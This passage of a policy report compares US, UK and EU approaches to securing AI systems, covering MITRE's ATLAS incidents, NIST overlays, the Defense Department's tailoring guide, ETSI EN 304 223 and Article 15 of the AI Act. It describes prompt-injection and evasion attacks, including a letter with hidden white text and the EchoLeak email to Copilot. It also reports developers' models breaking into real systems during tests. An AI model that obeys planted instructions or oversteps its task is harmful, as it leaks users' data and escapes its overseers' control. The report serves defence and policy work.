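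Researchers carried out one of the incidents, and MITRE links only one of the others to a state. Nine have no known attacker. For comparison, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 182 groups of attackers and 61 campaigns in the October 2026 version of ATT&CK. ATT&CK is older and covers far more kinds of attack, so it would be expected to have more entries, but 18 incidents are still limited evidence of what attackers usually do.

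Three of the nine attacks on models were frauds against identity checks, and they were lucrative. Two people in China collected $77 million with false invoices. A man who used wigs to fool ID.me filed at least 180 false claims and received at least $3.4 million by MITRE's account, or $2.5 million by other accounts. The methods were also simpler than those of researchers. MITRE's own red team once attacked a commercial face identification service in ten steps, which included training a stand-in model, calculating a pattern that would confuse it, and printing the pattern. The man who fooled ID.me wore the same wig in his selfie as on the forged licence.

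Prompt injection plays a part in about half of the 50 exercises, against products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but ATLAS has no incident in which a criminal succeeded with an indirect prompt injection. Only two of the 18 incidents involve instructions planted for somebody else's model to follow, and both attempts failed. Researchers tested the misleading malware text on several models and it did not work, and a syntax error stopped the prompt in Amazon's extension from running.

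The benefits office should not treat the letter with white type as a low priority, although a strict reading of threat-informed defence would rank it as one. The demonstrations were against products that people use every day, and an attacker needs little skill to copy them. In the EchoLeak demonstration, researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data even if nobody opened it. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Defenders should want to learn about attacks this way, before criminals use them.

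MITRE is right to include exercises, but they weaken its claim to offer something different from a survey of research. Most of ATLAS records what security researchers have managed to do. This is better evidence than a laboratory experiment on public data, but we can learn little from it about how often anyone else does the same. MITRE does not claim to measure frequency. ATLAS has one case study about ID.me, although the company found tens of thousands of attempts to fool its face checks.

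### What practitioners said

Surveys are another way to check whether catalogues match practice. The best known, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020), came out in the year the catalogue began. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, including developers of machine-learning systems and security staff. Twenty-five of the 28 said they did not have the right tools to secure these systems. Data poisoning worried them most, and Kumar and colleagues thought the fame of Tay might be the reason.

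If they were right, this is a problem for anyone who wants to plan from incidents, because one embarrassing news story can influence priorities as much as a fashion in research can. Most companies don't run a chatbot that learns directly from strangers, and they may have been worrying about the wrong thing.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about how their systems were set up, to find out whether attackers could have the access that research papers assume. It covered the six attacks that researchers study most and found that each was possible in at least some systems. But researchers often assumed that attackers had information that outsiders seldom have in practice.

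This fits the pattern in ATLAS, where real attackers change inputs by hand rather than calculating the changes, as academics do. It is also a reason not to rely on white-box tests alone. Both surveys predate the widespread use of agents, which read far more material from strangers than the systems described in the surveys.

### Why so few incidents come to light

Eighteen incidents in ten years could mean that attacks on AI are rare. More likely, most of them never reach a public record.

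Many victims do not know they have been attacked. When a face matcher is fooled, it returns "same person", as it does for an honest applicant, and nothing crashes. Even conventional attacks on AI systems can last a long time. Researchers at the security company Oligo found that intruders had been exploiting exposed AI computing clusters for at least seven months, and the fraud in China began in 2018.

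A company that knows its model was attacked has reasons to keep quiet. The news would embarrass it, and the details might help the next attacker. Data breach laws usually apply when personal data leaks, so the company may have no duty to tell anyone if its model wrongly approves a payment.

The usual channels for reporting software flaws also fit AI badly. Researchers at Lumia Security showed that an attacker who already had access to someone's computer could take over their sessions with three popular AI assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as "informational", and Microsoft replied that the attack did not cross a security boundary. The maintainers of the computing cluster software say the missing password check is a design decision, so the flaw has "disputed" status and some automatic scanners do not show it. Each of these decisions may be sound, but together they leave gaps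 in the record.

Which incidents become public also depends on who reports them. MITRE names a reporter for 17 of the 18 incidents. Eight of these reporters are security companies, for which a newly discovered attack is also good publicity, and only one is a government body, Ukraine's computer emergency response team.

In October 2024, MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, a confidential scheme that more than 15 companies had helped to develop (MITRE, 2024). IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) reports that MITRE's Christina Liaghati presented it as an answer to the shortage of real-world data on how AI systems are "attacked in the wild". Contributors describe the system, the people affected, the attacker and how the incident came to light, in a standard format that other security software can read. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), trusted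 contributors then receive the reports in a protected and anonymised form.

Anonymity should make companies more willing to report, but people outside the group cannot check the reports or learn from them directly, and a state unemployment office is less likely to belong to the group than a bank. Reporting is also voluntary. The House of Representatives' text of the 2027 US defence act also includes an incident-reporting programme. A legal duty to report would overcome companies' reluctance better than an invitation, but no reporting scheme can collect incidents that the victims have not noticed. To find those, organisations need to log their models' inputs and outputs and have somebody read the logs. MITRE lists such logging as a mitigation, and it would probably improve the record of attacks as much as a new reporting form would.

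### When there is no outside attacker

MITRE defines each tactic by what "the adversary" is doing, and assumes that the adversary is not the system's owner. NIST makes the same assumption in its taxonomy, which excludes errors that no attacker caused.

In mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Nobody outside had hijacked them.

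For the targeted organisations, these were outside attacks, which ATT&CK may describe well enough. The developers' position is harder to classify. A developer writing a threat model for its own test laboratory may not think to list the model being tested as an attacker.

Some of MITRE's mitigations would help anyway. Separating an agent from other systems, limiting its permissions and requiring approval for serious actions work much the same way whether a criminal has hijacked the agent or the agent has gone too far in pursuing its task. Filters for hostile text would not help, because there was no hostile text. MITRE also lists training a model to stay within its assigned task as a mitigation, so its analysts have given some thought to agents that exceed their instructions.

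AI Incident Sharing accepts reports of "attacks or accidents", so a developer could report a break-in of this kind there. Turning the report into an ATLAS case study would be harder, because each case study has a field for the actor, and MITRE's analysts would have to decide whether to enter the model, the company that built it, or the people who ran the test. The July 2026 release has no case studies of these events, most of which became public after it.

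## Extending existing security controls to AI in the United States

About half of the real incidents in ATLAS were conventional attacks, such as the theft of cloud credentials. US agencies have had procedures against such attacks for years, and American officials have mostly chosen to apply the same procedures to AI systems. They regard an AI system as an information system that, like a payroll system, runs on servers, holds data, has user accounts and depends on suppliers.

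*COSAiS Use Cases*, a web page about NIST's work on controls for AI, gives the reasoning for extending existing controls. The security of an AI system depends heavily on the computers and networks it runs on. Many organisations already protect these with NIST's controls and have people who know how to plan the controls and check that they work. They can therefore manage the risks to AI "using methods similar to those required for any type of software".

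### Seven steps to an authorisation

Federal agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, a procedure for deciding how to secure a computer system and whether to let it run. Suppose a federal agency wants to check claimants' identities with a face matcher like the unemployment office's. It would take seven steps:

1. Prepare: decide who is responsible for which risks, and how much risk the agency will tolerate.
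2. Categorise: judge whether a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do low, moderate or high harm.
3. Select: take NIST's standard set of controls for that level (the baseline) and adjust it to the system.
4. Implement the controls.
5. Assess: have an assessor check the controls against a written plan and report any that are missing or do not work.
6. Authorise: ask a senior official for permission to run the system.
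7. Monitor the system and its controls for as long as it runs.

The controls come from SP 800-53, which has 20 families covering everything from staff screening to power supplies. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for "Least Privilege", which means that people and programs get only the access they need. Many controls have optional enhancements, marked by a second number in brackets. For example, SA-11 covers developers testing what they build, and SA-11(02) adds threat modelling. Some controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to repeat a check. Each control also has a "discussion", which explains it without adding a requirement.

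An agency tailors a baseline by dropping controls that do not apply, adding others and setting any values the controls leave open. An overlay spares agencies some of this work because one group does the tailoring for a whole class of systems.

In the sixth step, the authorising official reads the assessor's report and the agency's list of unfixed weaknesses, with dates for fixing them, and then accepts or refuses the residual risk. An official who accepts it issues an authorisation to operate. If the agency later pays a fraudster because of a false match by the face matcher, it can at least find out who accepted that risk and on what evidence.

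Some existing security rules fit AI well. One long-standing principle is that sensitive information should not flow into less protected systems. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), a MITRE report on securing AI in federal agencies, applies this principle to models. If a model changes after exposure to tax records, for example through further training, someone may be able to extract the records by querying it. The agency should then protect the model as carefully as the records, a rule that assessors can understand and enforce even if they have never trained a model.

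### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing a series of SP 800-53 overlays for AI. It published a concept paper in August 2025 under the name COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project COSIS, to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". There are five use cases:

| Use case | Example | Planned document |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A classifier that screens job applications | IR 8605A |
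| Adapting and using generative AI | An assistant built on a large language model | IR 8605B |
| Security controls for AI developers | A company that trains its own models | IR 8605C |
| Using a single AI agent | A program that plans and acts with little supervision | IR 8605D |
| Using several agents together | Agents that divide a task between them | IR 8605D |

Agencies can combine overlays. An office that ran both the face matcher and the program that summarises letters would need the first two. If it also let the summariser send email by itself, it would probably need the single-agent overlay.

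The most detailed account of an overlay so far is an outline of the predictive overlay, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. It covers two uses, screening job applicants and predicting when machines will need maintenance. NIST's staff match the attacks in NIST's own taxonomy to controls, then mark the controls that an agency should already have and tailor the selection. They assume that the agency has categorised its system as moderate and put the whole moderate baseline in place, though they asked reviewers whether this assumption was sound.

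The outline has eleven worked examples, including RA-05, "Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning". The general control leaves the scanning frequency blank, and the outline fills it in with scans when the system goes into service, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at further intervals that depend on the risk. The outline also adds advice that agencies extend their scanning to model files and to machine-learning libraries, which developers update often. The entry notes that RA-05 is already in the moderate baseline, applies throughout the system's life, and is relevant to targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) and model poisoning (NISTAML.026).

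This would be an improvement for the face matcher. If the supplier retrained the model in March, the agency would scan again that month instead of waiting for its next routine scan. The scan might find an outdated library with a known flaw, but it would not find that the matcher accepts a man in a wig, because scanners look for known software flaws and the software may have none.

RA-05 is the only one of the eleven controls in which NIST fills in a blank. For the other ten it only adds discussion, and it does not change the wording of any requirement. Agencies would still do more under the overlay than before, because six of the eleven are outside the moderate baseline. But the overlay contains little on evasion. NIST links four of the controls to evasion (NISTAML.022), and these cover analysis of the effects of changes, threat modelling, quality metrics, and the reuse of lessons from earlier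 systems, none of which would stop an altered input. The discussion of SI-04(02), on real-time monitoring, mentions detecting evasion, but the only identifier next to it is the one for model extraction (NISTAML.031), so anyone who searched the overlay by identifier would miss it.

The outline is explicitly incomplete. It lists 48 more controls and enhancements that NIST might include, from penetration testing to automatic voltage control.

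NIST is also behind schedule. It first aimed to release a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. In early December 2026, the project's main page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the concept paper and the outline. NIST intends to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, agencies have to tailor the controls themselves. The overlay for agents is planned last, although most of the recent additions to ATLAS concern agents.

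### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's other project is for any organisation that uses AI, public or private. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a good security programme should achieve. An outcome is broader than a control. One, for example, is that the organisation understands its legal obligations on cybersecurity. For each outcome, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, propose a priority in each of three focus areas:

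- "Secure" is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, along with their data and suppliers.
- "Defend" is about using AI to improve the organisation's own security, for instance to sort through alerts.
- "Thwart" is about preparing for attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails.

Adversarial machine learning belongs mainly under "Secure". Organisations should typically address priority 1 outcomes first and priority 2 outcomes next. Priority 3, "foundational", covers important but less urgent outcomes. Keeping statements of risk tolerance up to date is priority 2 under "Secure" and priority 1 under "Thwart", because new kinds of attack may require new limits. Telling the people who depend on a service what it can and cannot do is priority 1 under "Secure", since they need to know when an AI system makes mistakes and what to do about them.

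Understanding the organisation's mission has priority 3 in all three areas, with the note "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Megas and colleagues repeat this note throughout the section on governance wherever they found nothing specific to AI. It is a fair summary of the American position. But they also accept that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data and can be hard to fix, and they describe setting priorities as subjective.

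Like the overlays, the profile is unfinished. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered no later draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the themes participants discussed in January, including the profile's stability over time and ideas for more specific guidance based on risk. It will be hard to provide both, because specific advice about AI goes out of date quickly.

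### The Defense Department's tailoring guide

Department of Defense staff can already use the second version of the department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, issued in July 2025 (DoD, 2025). The guide applies to AI systems that the department runs or that contractors run on its behalf. It uses controls from a catalogue for national security systems that draws on SP 800-53.

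The guide divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, meaning the servers, storage and networks that host the model. The infrastructure must have an authorisation to operate, but the model does not need its own. A team assesses the model and adds the evidence to the infrastructure's file, including where the model came from, how its developers trained it, and the results of scans and tests. Adding a model to an authorised system typically does not require a new authorisation, although the authorising official can insist on one.

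This arrangement lets the department change models quickly, but it leaves some doubt about who is responsible for them. According to the guide, authorising officials are "not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. That makes sense for ordinary errors, because a security official is in no position to judge whether a maintenance forecast is accurate enough. It is less clear for a face matcher, because accepting a stranger in a wig is both a performance failure and a security breach. The people responsible for security and those responsible for performance could each reasonably think that the other was dealing with it.

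An appendix to the guide has two tables for each of four stages: design and acquisition, development, deployment, and monitoring. The first table lists threats, most of them from ATLAS, with a general mitigation for each. The second lists controls and shows whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. DoD presents the tables as a starting point and lets the people responsible for each system decide which controls are appropriate and feasible. Those people cannot skip steps of the Risk Management Framework, and they have to document departures from the baseline so that the authorising official can see them.

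The guide makes it difficult to match a particular threat to a particular control. Its deployment table lists evasion as one of 23 threats, along with intellectual property theft, misconfiguration and denial of service. All 23 share a single mitigation, which is to secure the operating environment with configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. The matching table lists more than 100 controls and enhancements without linking any of them to evasion. Input validation is on the same list as wireless access and the transport of storage media. Evasion appears again at the monitoring stage, with only five controls, all about monitoring, incidents or scanning. An experienced engineer could pick out the relevant controls, but she would rely more on her own knowledge than on the guide.

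### Following evasion through SAFE-AI

Kressel and colleagues connect threats to controls. Their report is MITRE's work, not government policy, but they wrote it for people who secure and assess systems under the Risk Management Framework, and its examples come mostly from civilian agencies. They add material to only three of the framework's seven steps (prepare, select and assess). They also keep the existing reporting requirements so that assessment teams can keep working in a familiar way.

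The main table lists AI threats, most with an ATLAS identifier. For each threat, it gives controls for the environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform (the software around the model), the model, and the data, and it describes the residual risk. Across all the threats, Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls from SP 800-53 that may need special attention in AI systems.

SAFE-AI lists three controls for "Evade AI model", which has the same ATLAS identifier, AML.T0015, as the fraud against ID.me. The last column below is a judgement about the face matcher and does not come from the report.

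| Control | What it asks for | Effect on a man in a wig |
|---|---|---|
| AC-02(12), account monitoring for atypical usage | Watch accounts for unusual activity | May reveal a long run of attempts, but not one attempt that works first time |
| AC-04(15), detection of unsanctioned information | Look for forbidden content in information that moves through the system | Very little, because the system is supposed to receive photographs of faces |
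| SI-10, information input validation | Check that an input has the right form | Very little, because the photograph is a valid image file |

All three controls are under the platform heading, and the model heading is empty. In the residual risk column, Kressel and colleagues write that "carefully crafted malicious input is difficult to prevent". Their example is tax forms that go into a system without anyone at the tax agency looking at them first, which would leave an opening for this kind of attack.

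Six controls address indirect prompt injection, the attack in the letter with white type. They include least privilege and system monitoring, and again all of them are for the platform. Kressel and colleagues point out that the hostile text can come from any source the agency does not control, which limits what the controls can achieve. For a benefits office, that includes anything people send it.

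The residual risk column is probably the most useful part of SAFE-AI. It shows an authorising official what risk of evasion remains once the listed controls are in place, so the official can ask for further controls, such as a person to check doubtful matches. An official who saw only the list of controls might think that the agency had dealt with evasion.

### What Congress has asked for

Congress put the American approach into law for the Defense Department in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Two sections of the act cover the security of AI systems.

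Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on cybersecurity and governance for all the AI the department uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the policy has to address risks such as counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. The department must add the policy to its existing cybersecurity frameworks.

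Section 1513 is about AI that the department buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The Secretary of Defense must develop a security framework that covers, among other things:

- insider threats and staff training;
- supply chains, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning;
- adversarial tampering;
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and their data;
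- continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

The framework must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification for defence contractors. The department must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it have to follow the framework. Requirements should be proportionate to the risk and strictest for the most capable systems.

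The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of these requirements against how much they would slow AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act, contrast this with a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They expect the department to lean towards speed and think Congress may have to be persistent if it wants a serious analysis of the risks. Congress has also added some pressure for speed through Section 1521, which sets mandatory timelines for authorising officials who deal with cloud-hosted systems.

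Section 1513 gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to report its progress to the congressional defence committees. Whether it did so is unclear. Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, give the deadline but do not say whether the department met it. The section does not require publication, so the committees could have received the report without the public knowing. Even a report delivered on time might contain little, because the section sets no deadline for the framework itself.

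Section 1533 may do more to settle who is responsible for the model. It requires a team from across the department to write a standard method for assessing AI models, including their performance, testing and security. The method is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year within the department, so a powerful system with few users could be exempt.

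### Can every control pass and the model still fail?

The practical case for extending existing controls is strong. Agencies already have assessors, contract clauses, reporting forms and officials who can refuse to approve a system, and rebuilding all of this for AI alone would take years. The controls also deal directly with conventional attacks, such as password theft.

However, the saving in trained staff is smaller than it looks. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors trained on conventional systems may miss AI-specific threats, and they advise agencies to bring in AI specialists. They also point out that most organisations will acquire large language models from someone else, with "little or no method" of finding out what risks the models carry. An assessor can confirm that the agency asked the supplier where the training data came from, but checking the answer is much harder.

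A more basic objection is that a control can be fully in place while the model stays easy to fool. Suppose an assessor visits the agency with the face matcher. Staff monitor accounts for unusual activity, the software rejects files that are not proper images, and the latest scan found nothing, so all of these controls pass. Testers wearing wigs then get past the matcher on one attempt in three. The assessor has made no mistake, because the controls cover the agency's practices and not how the model responds to such attempts.

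Supporters of the approach can answer that SP 800-53 already allows for such tests. Penetration testing is on NIST's list of candidates for the predictive overlay. The new discussion of SA-15(01), one of the eleven worked examples, suggests that an agency's quality metrics can include resilience against known types of attack, and that agencies should not deploy models that fall short. An agency could decide that no more than 1 per cent of disguises may succeed, and the assessor could then check the model against that limit.

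Existing controls can use a measured result, but they do not ensure that anyone produces one. SA-15(01) is not in the moderate baseline. The agency chooses the metric and the threshold, and an agency in a hurry has an incentive to choose ones that its model already meets. The outline does not specify which disguises to try, how many attempts to allow, or how much the attacker should know. DoD's guide leaves the same gap. It acknowledges that there is no single answer to what evidence is sufficient, and relies on the authorising official's judgement.

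NIST could close part of this gap in the finished overlays. It has asked reviewers whether they need any controls that SP 800-53 lacks. A good candidate would require an agency to have its model attacked before deployment and to give the authorising official the attack success rate and the threat model assumed in the test.

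## Separate security standards for AI in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British and European officials have written new security documents for AI instead of adding to an existing catalogue of controls. They believe AI differs enough from other software to need its own minimum requirements, and they want outsiders to be able to check whether a company meets them.

A company can pass an ordinary security audit without anyone checking where its training data came from or whether its chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a letter. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart. A separate baseline also suits companies that have no security programme to extend. A start-up that sells a face matcher may lack the assessors and authorising officials that a US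 agency has, and it will find 16 pages on AI easier to start with than NIST's general catalogue.

AI security standards are only partly separate from ordinary security standards. ETSI classes AI security as part of cybersecurity, and many of the requirements in EN 304 223, such as an incident plan and a published policy on reporting vulnerabilities, would apply equally well to conventional software such as a payroll system.

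### From advice to a European Standard

EN 304 223 is partly based on voluntary guidelines for developing AI systems securely. The UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidelines together and published them in November 2023. They covered four stages, from design to operation and maintenance.

In January 2025 the British government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The code had 13 principles, divided into numbered provisions, and named the kinds of organisation responsible for each, so a buyer could go through it line by line with a supplier.

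ETSI published its own version in April 2025 as a technical specification, ETSI TS 104 223. ETSI's technical committees can approve such specifications without a vote by national standards bodies. Compliance remained voluntary, but purchasing departments in any country could now cite a recognised standards body's document in their contracts.

SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports that the national bodies did vote on the next version. The approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025 and resulted in EN 304 223. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. EN 304 223 remains voluntary for companies. ETSI's magazine article *A world first* (2026) calls it "the first global standard" of its kind, but no standards body outside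 Europe has to adopt it.

In 2025 the document went from a specification to a European Standard, but it grew only from 15 pages to 16, and its definition of end-users still refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code". The trade association techUK reports in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the British government will update its code, on which the standard was based, to match the European Standard.

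### What EN 304 223 requires

The standard covers AI models and systems intended for deployment, including generative AI. ETSI did not design it for academics who build and test systems only for research. It has no risk or size threshold, so it applies to a small firm's chatbot as well as a bank's fraud detector.

Nearly all the duties apply to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy and maintain one, and Data Custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. One organisation can have several roles. The unemployment office with the face matcher is a System Operator, and its supplier is the Developer. If the office retrained the model on applicants' photographs, it would also become a Developer and have more duties.

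The other two groups, End-users and Affected Entities, mainly receive information and help. ETSI defines Affected Entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which is probably a mistake for "indirectly affected". Under the literal wording, a claimant whose letter a model has summarised belongs to neither group, because she does not use the system but its output affects her directly.

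ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and allow "must" only in quotations. A company that claims to conform has to meet every "shall" that applies to it but can disregard any "should". The table counts the provisions under each principle, with sub-provisions counted separately. A provision that contains both words is counted under "shall".

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" |
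|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design for security | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
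| | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |

In total, 49 provisions contain a requirement and 23 contain only a recommendation. Requirements are most common where ordinary security practice is well established, as in supply chains and inventories. Recommendations outnumber requirements in human oversight, testing and monitoring, which are the parts of the standard most likely to reveal that someone is deceiving the model. For example, the standard requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they check them for signs of an attack.

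Some of the requirements would stop real attacks. Provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to work. If a benefits office followed this provision, a program that only summarises letters could not send email, so the letter with white type could not make the program email the case file.

### Two provisions on adversarial attacks

Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to requiring resistance. Under it, developers and operators must build systems that can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI does not define "withstand". A face matcher that stops 99 out of 100 disguises might qualify, but it is much less clear whether one that stops 80 would.

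Two other provisions of the standard weigh against a strict assessor's possible reading that every attack must fail, and a supplier whose product does badly could cite both. ETSI warns in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after organisations apply controls. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets operators consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance of risk.

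The testing provisions require tests but not a particular result. Developers shall ensure that they have tested what they release "as part of a security assessment process", and operators shall test before deployment. The face matcher's supplier has tested its product whether it tries 200 photographs with altered pixels and no wigs, or tries wigs and finds that one in three gets through. Using independent testers with relevant skills is recommended ("should") but not required.

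Provision 5.1.3-1, on threat modelling, first requires threat analysis and security risk management, which any competent security team already does. The next sentence covers AI but is only a recommendation. Threat modelling "should" include regular reviews and address attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference. A company could therefore conform with a threat model that covers only passwords and servers, which is odd for a standard meant to address what is different about AI.

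The examples are also an odd choice. Two of the three are privacy attacks, which ATLAS records more often as research demonstrations than as crimes. None of the 72 provisions names evasion or prompt injection, although the general wording of provision 5.1.2-2 covers both. The reading list for the principle includes MITRE's mitigations and the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, so a careful team would soon find them.

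Under a related but stronger requirement, provision 5.1.3-1.1, organisations shall repeat their threat modelling to deal with risks from any new setting or configuration option. If the benefits office gave its summariser access to email, an assessor could ask to see the revised threat model, and not having one would be a clear failure.

An assessor can easily check documents of this kind. A dated threat model like the four-line one for the unemployment office, with a record of revisions, would be good evidence of analysis. Evidence that a system withstands attack is harder to specify. A careful assessor would want the threat model, the attacks tried, the number of attempts, the attack success rate, and a limit the supplier had set before the test. A less careful assessor might accept a design document with a paragraph on input filters. EN 304 223 does not rule out the less careful approach,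 so two companies could conform on very different evidence.

### Guides for implementers and assessors

ETSI has put much of the detail in companion documents. The implementation guide, TR 104 128, explains the AI life cycle and gives examples of how to meet the provisions. In his slides, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, presents an implementation guide as help for organisations throughout the AI supply chain (Cadzow, 2025).

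TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, is the more important document for assessors. ETSI describes it as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223, so it could specify what counts as evidence of "withstanding" an attack. In January 2026, a month after EN 304 223 came out, techUK reported that TS 104 216 was still in development.

ETSI also has an older report on security testing, TR 104 066 of July 2024. According to KIOS's *Certification and evaluation*, a list of standards from a Cypriot research centre, it covers test oracles (ways of deciding whether an output is wrong) and criteria for how much testing is enough. The oracle is simple for the face matcher, because the testers know who is under the wig, but deciding how many disguises to try is hard. Even the oracle is difficult for the summariser, because a summary can mislead without containing a false sentence.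 The report covers testing of individual components but not of whole systems, where a hijacked summariser would do damage.

A test result can also go out of date when a supplier retrains the model. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuous conformity assessment, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that keep changing.

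A company can claim to meet EN 304 223 without following TR 104 128 or TS 104 216, which the standard lists only as informative references. The standard has no normative references, so a company can choose its own test method.

### Article 15 and how harmonised standards work

The EU has gone further than Britain by putting resistance to attack into law. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Its fifth paragraph requires them to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers have to take measures against:

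- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of ready-made components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The measures are to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. Against a man in a wig, prevention could mean training the face matcher on disguises, and detection noticing repeated attempts from one device. The office could respond by sending doubtful cases to staff, resolve the problem by correcting the model, and limit the loss by delaying large payments. Article 15 sets no figures, so the required level of protection depends on what "appropriate" means, and companies need to know that before they sell anything.

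Harmonised standards are supposed to tell them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the procedure:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft.
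3. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act.
4. If the standard reflects the Act accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. After that, an authority that thinks a provider has broken the Act has to disprove conformity, whereas otherwise the provider would have to demonstrate it. According to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the relevant requirement. If a cited standard did not cover model poisoning, a provider that followed it would still have to show by other means that it had dealt with that threat.

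The procedure has been slow. Slides from the Council of the EU give April 2025 as the original deadline for the AI standards and August 2026 as the next one, the month the high-risk rules were due to apply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. Under this measure, which they call exceptional and temporary, they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A standard may therefore be published with a gap that an engineer had already pointed out during the enquiry.

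The delay also changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment or law enforcement (Annex III of the Act);
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I).

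A type of system already on the market by then generally does not have to meet the rules until its design changes significantly. This gives suppliers a reason not to change an old design, even when attackers have learned how to fool it.

The Act applies to any provider that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the provider is established, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But Annex III excludes biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The unemployment office's face matcher does only this, so Article 15 would probably not cover it, although frauds against identity checks are among the best-documented attacks on AI. Article 15 might cover the summariser if the benefits office used it to judge who is eligible, though the Act exempts some systems that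 only do preparatory work. EN 304 223 covers both the face matcher and the summariser.

### The draft standard for Article 15

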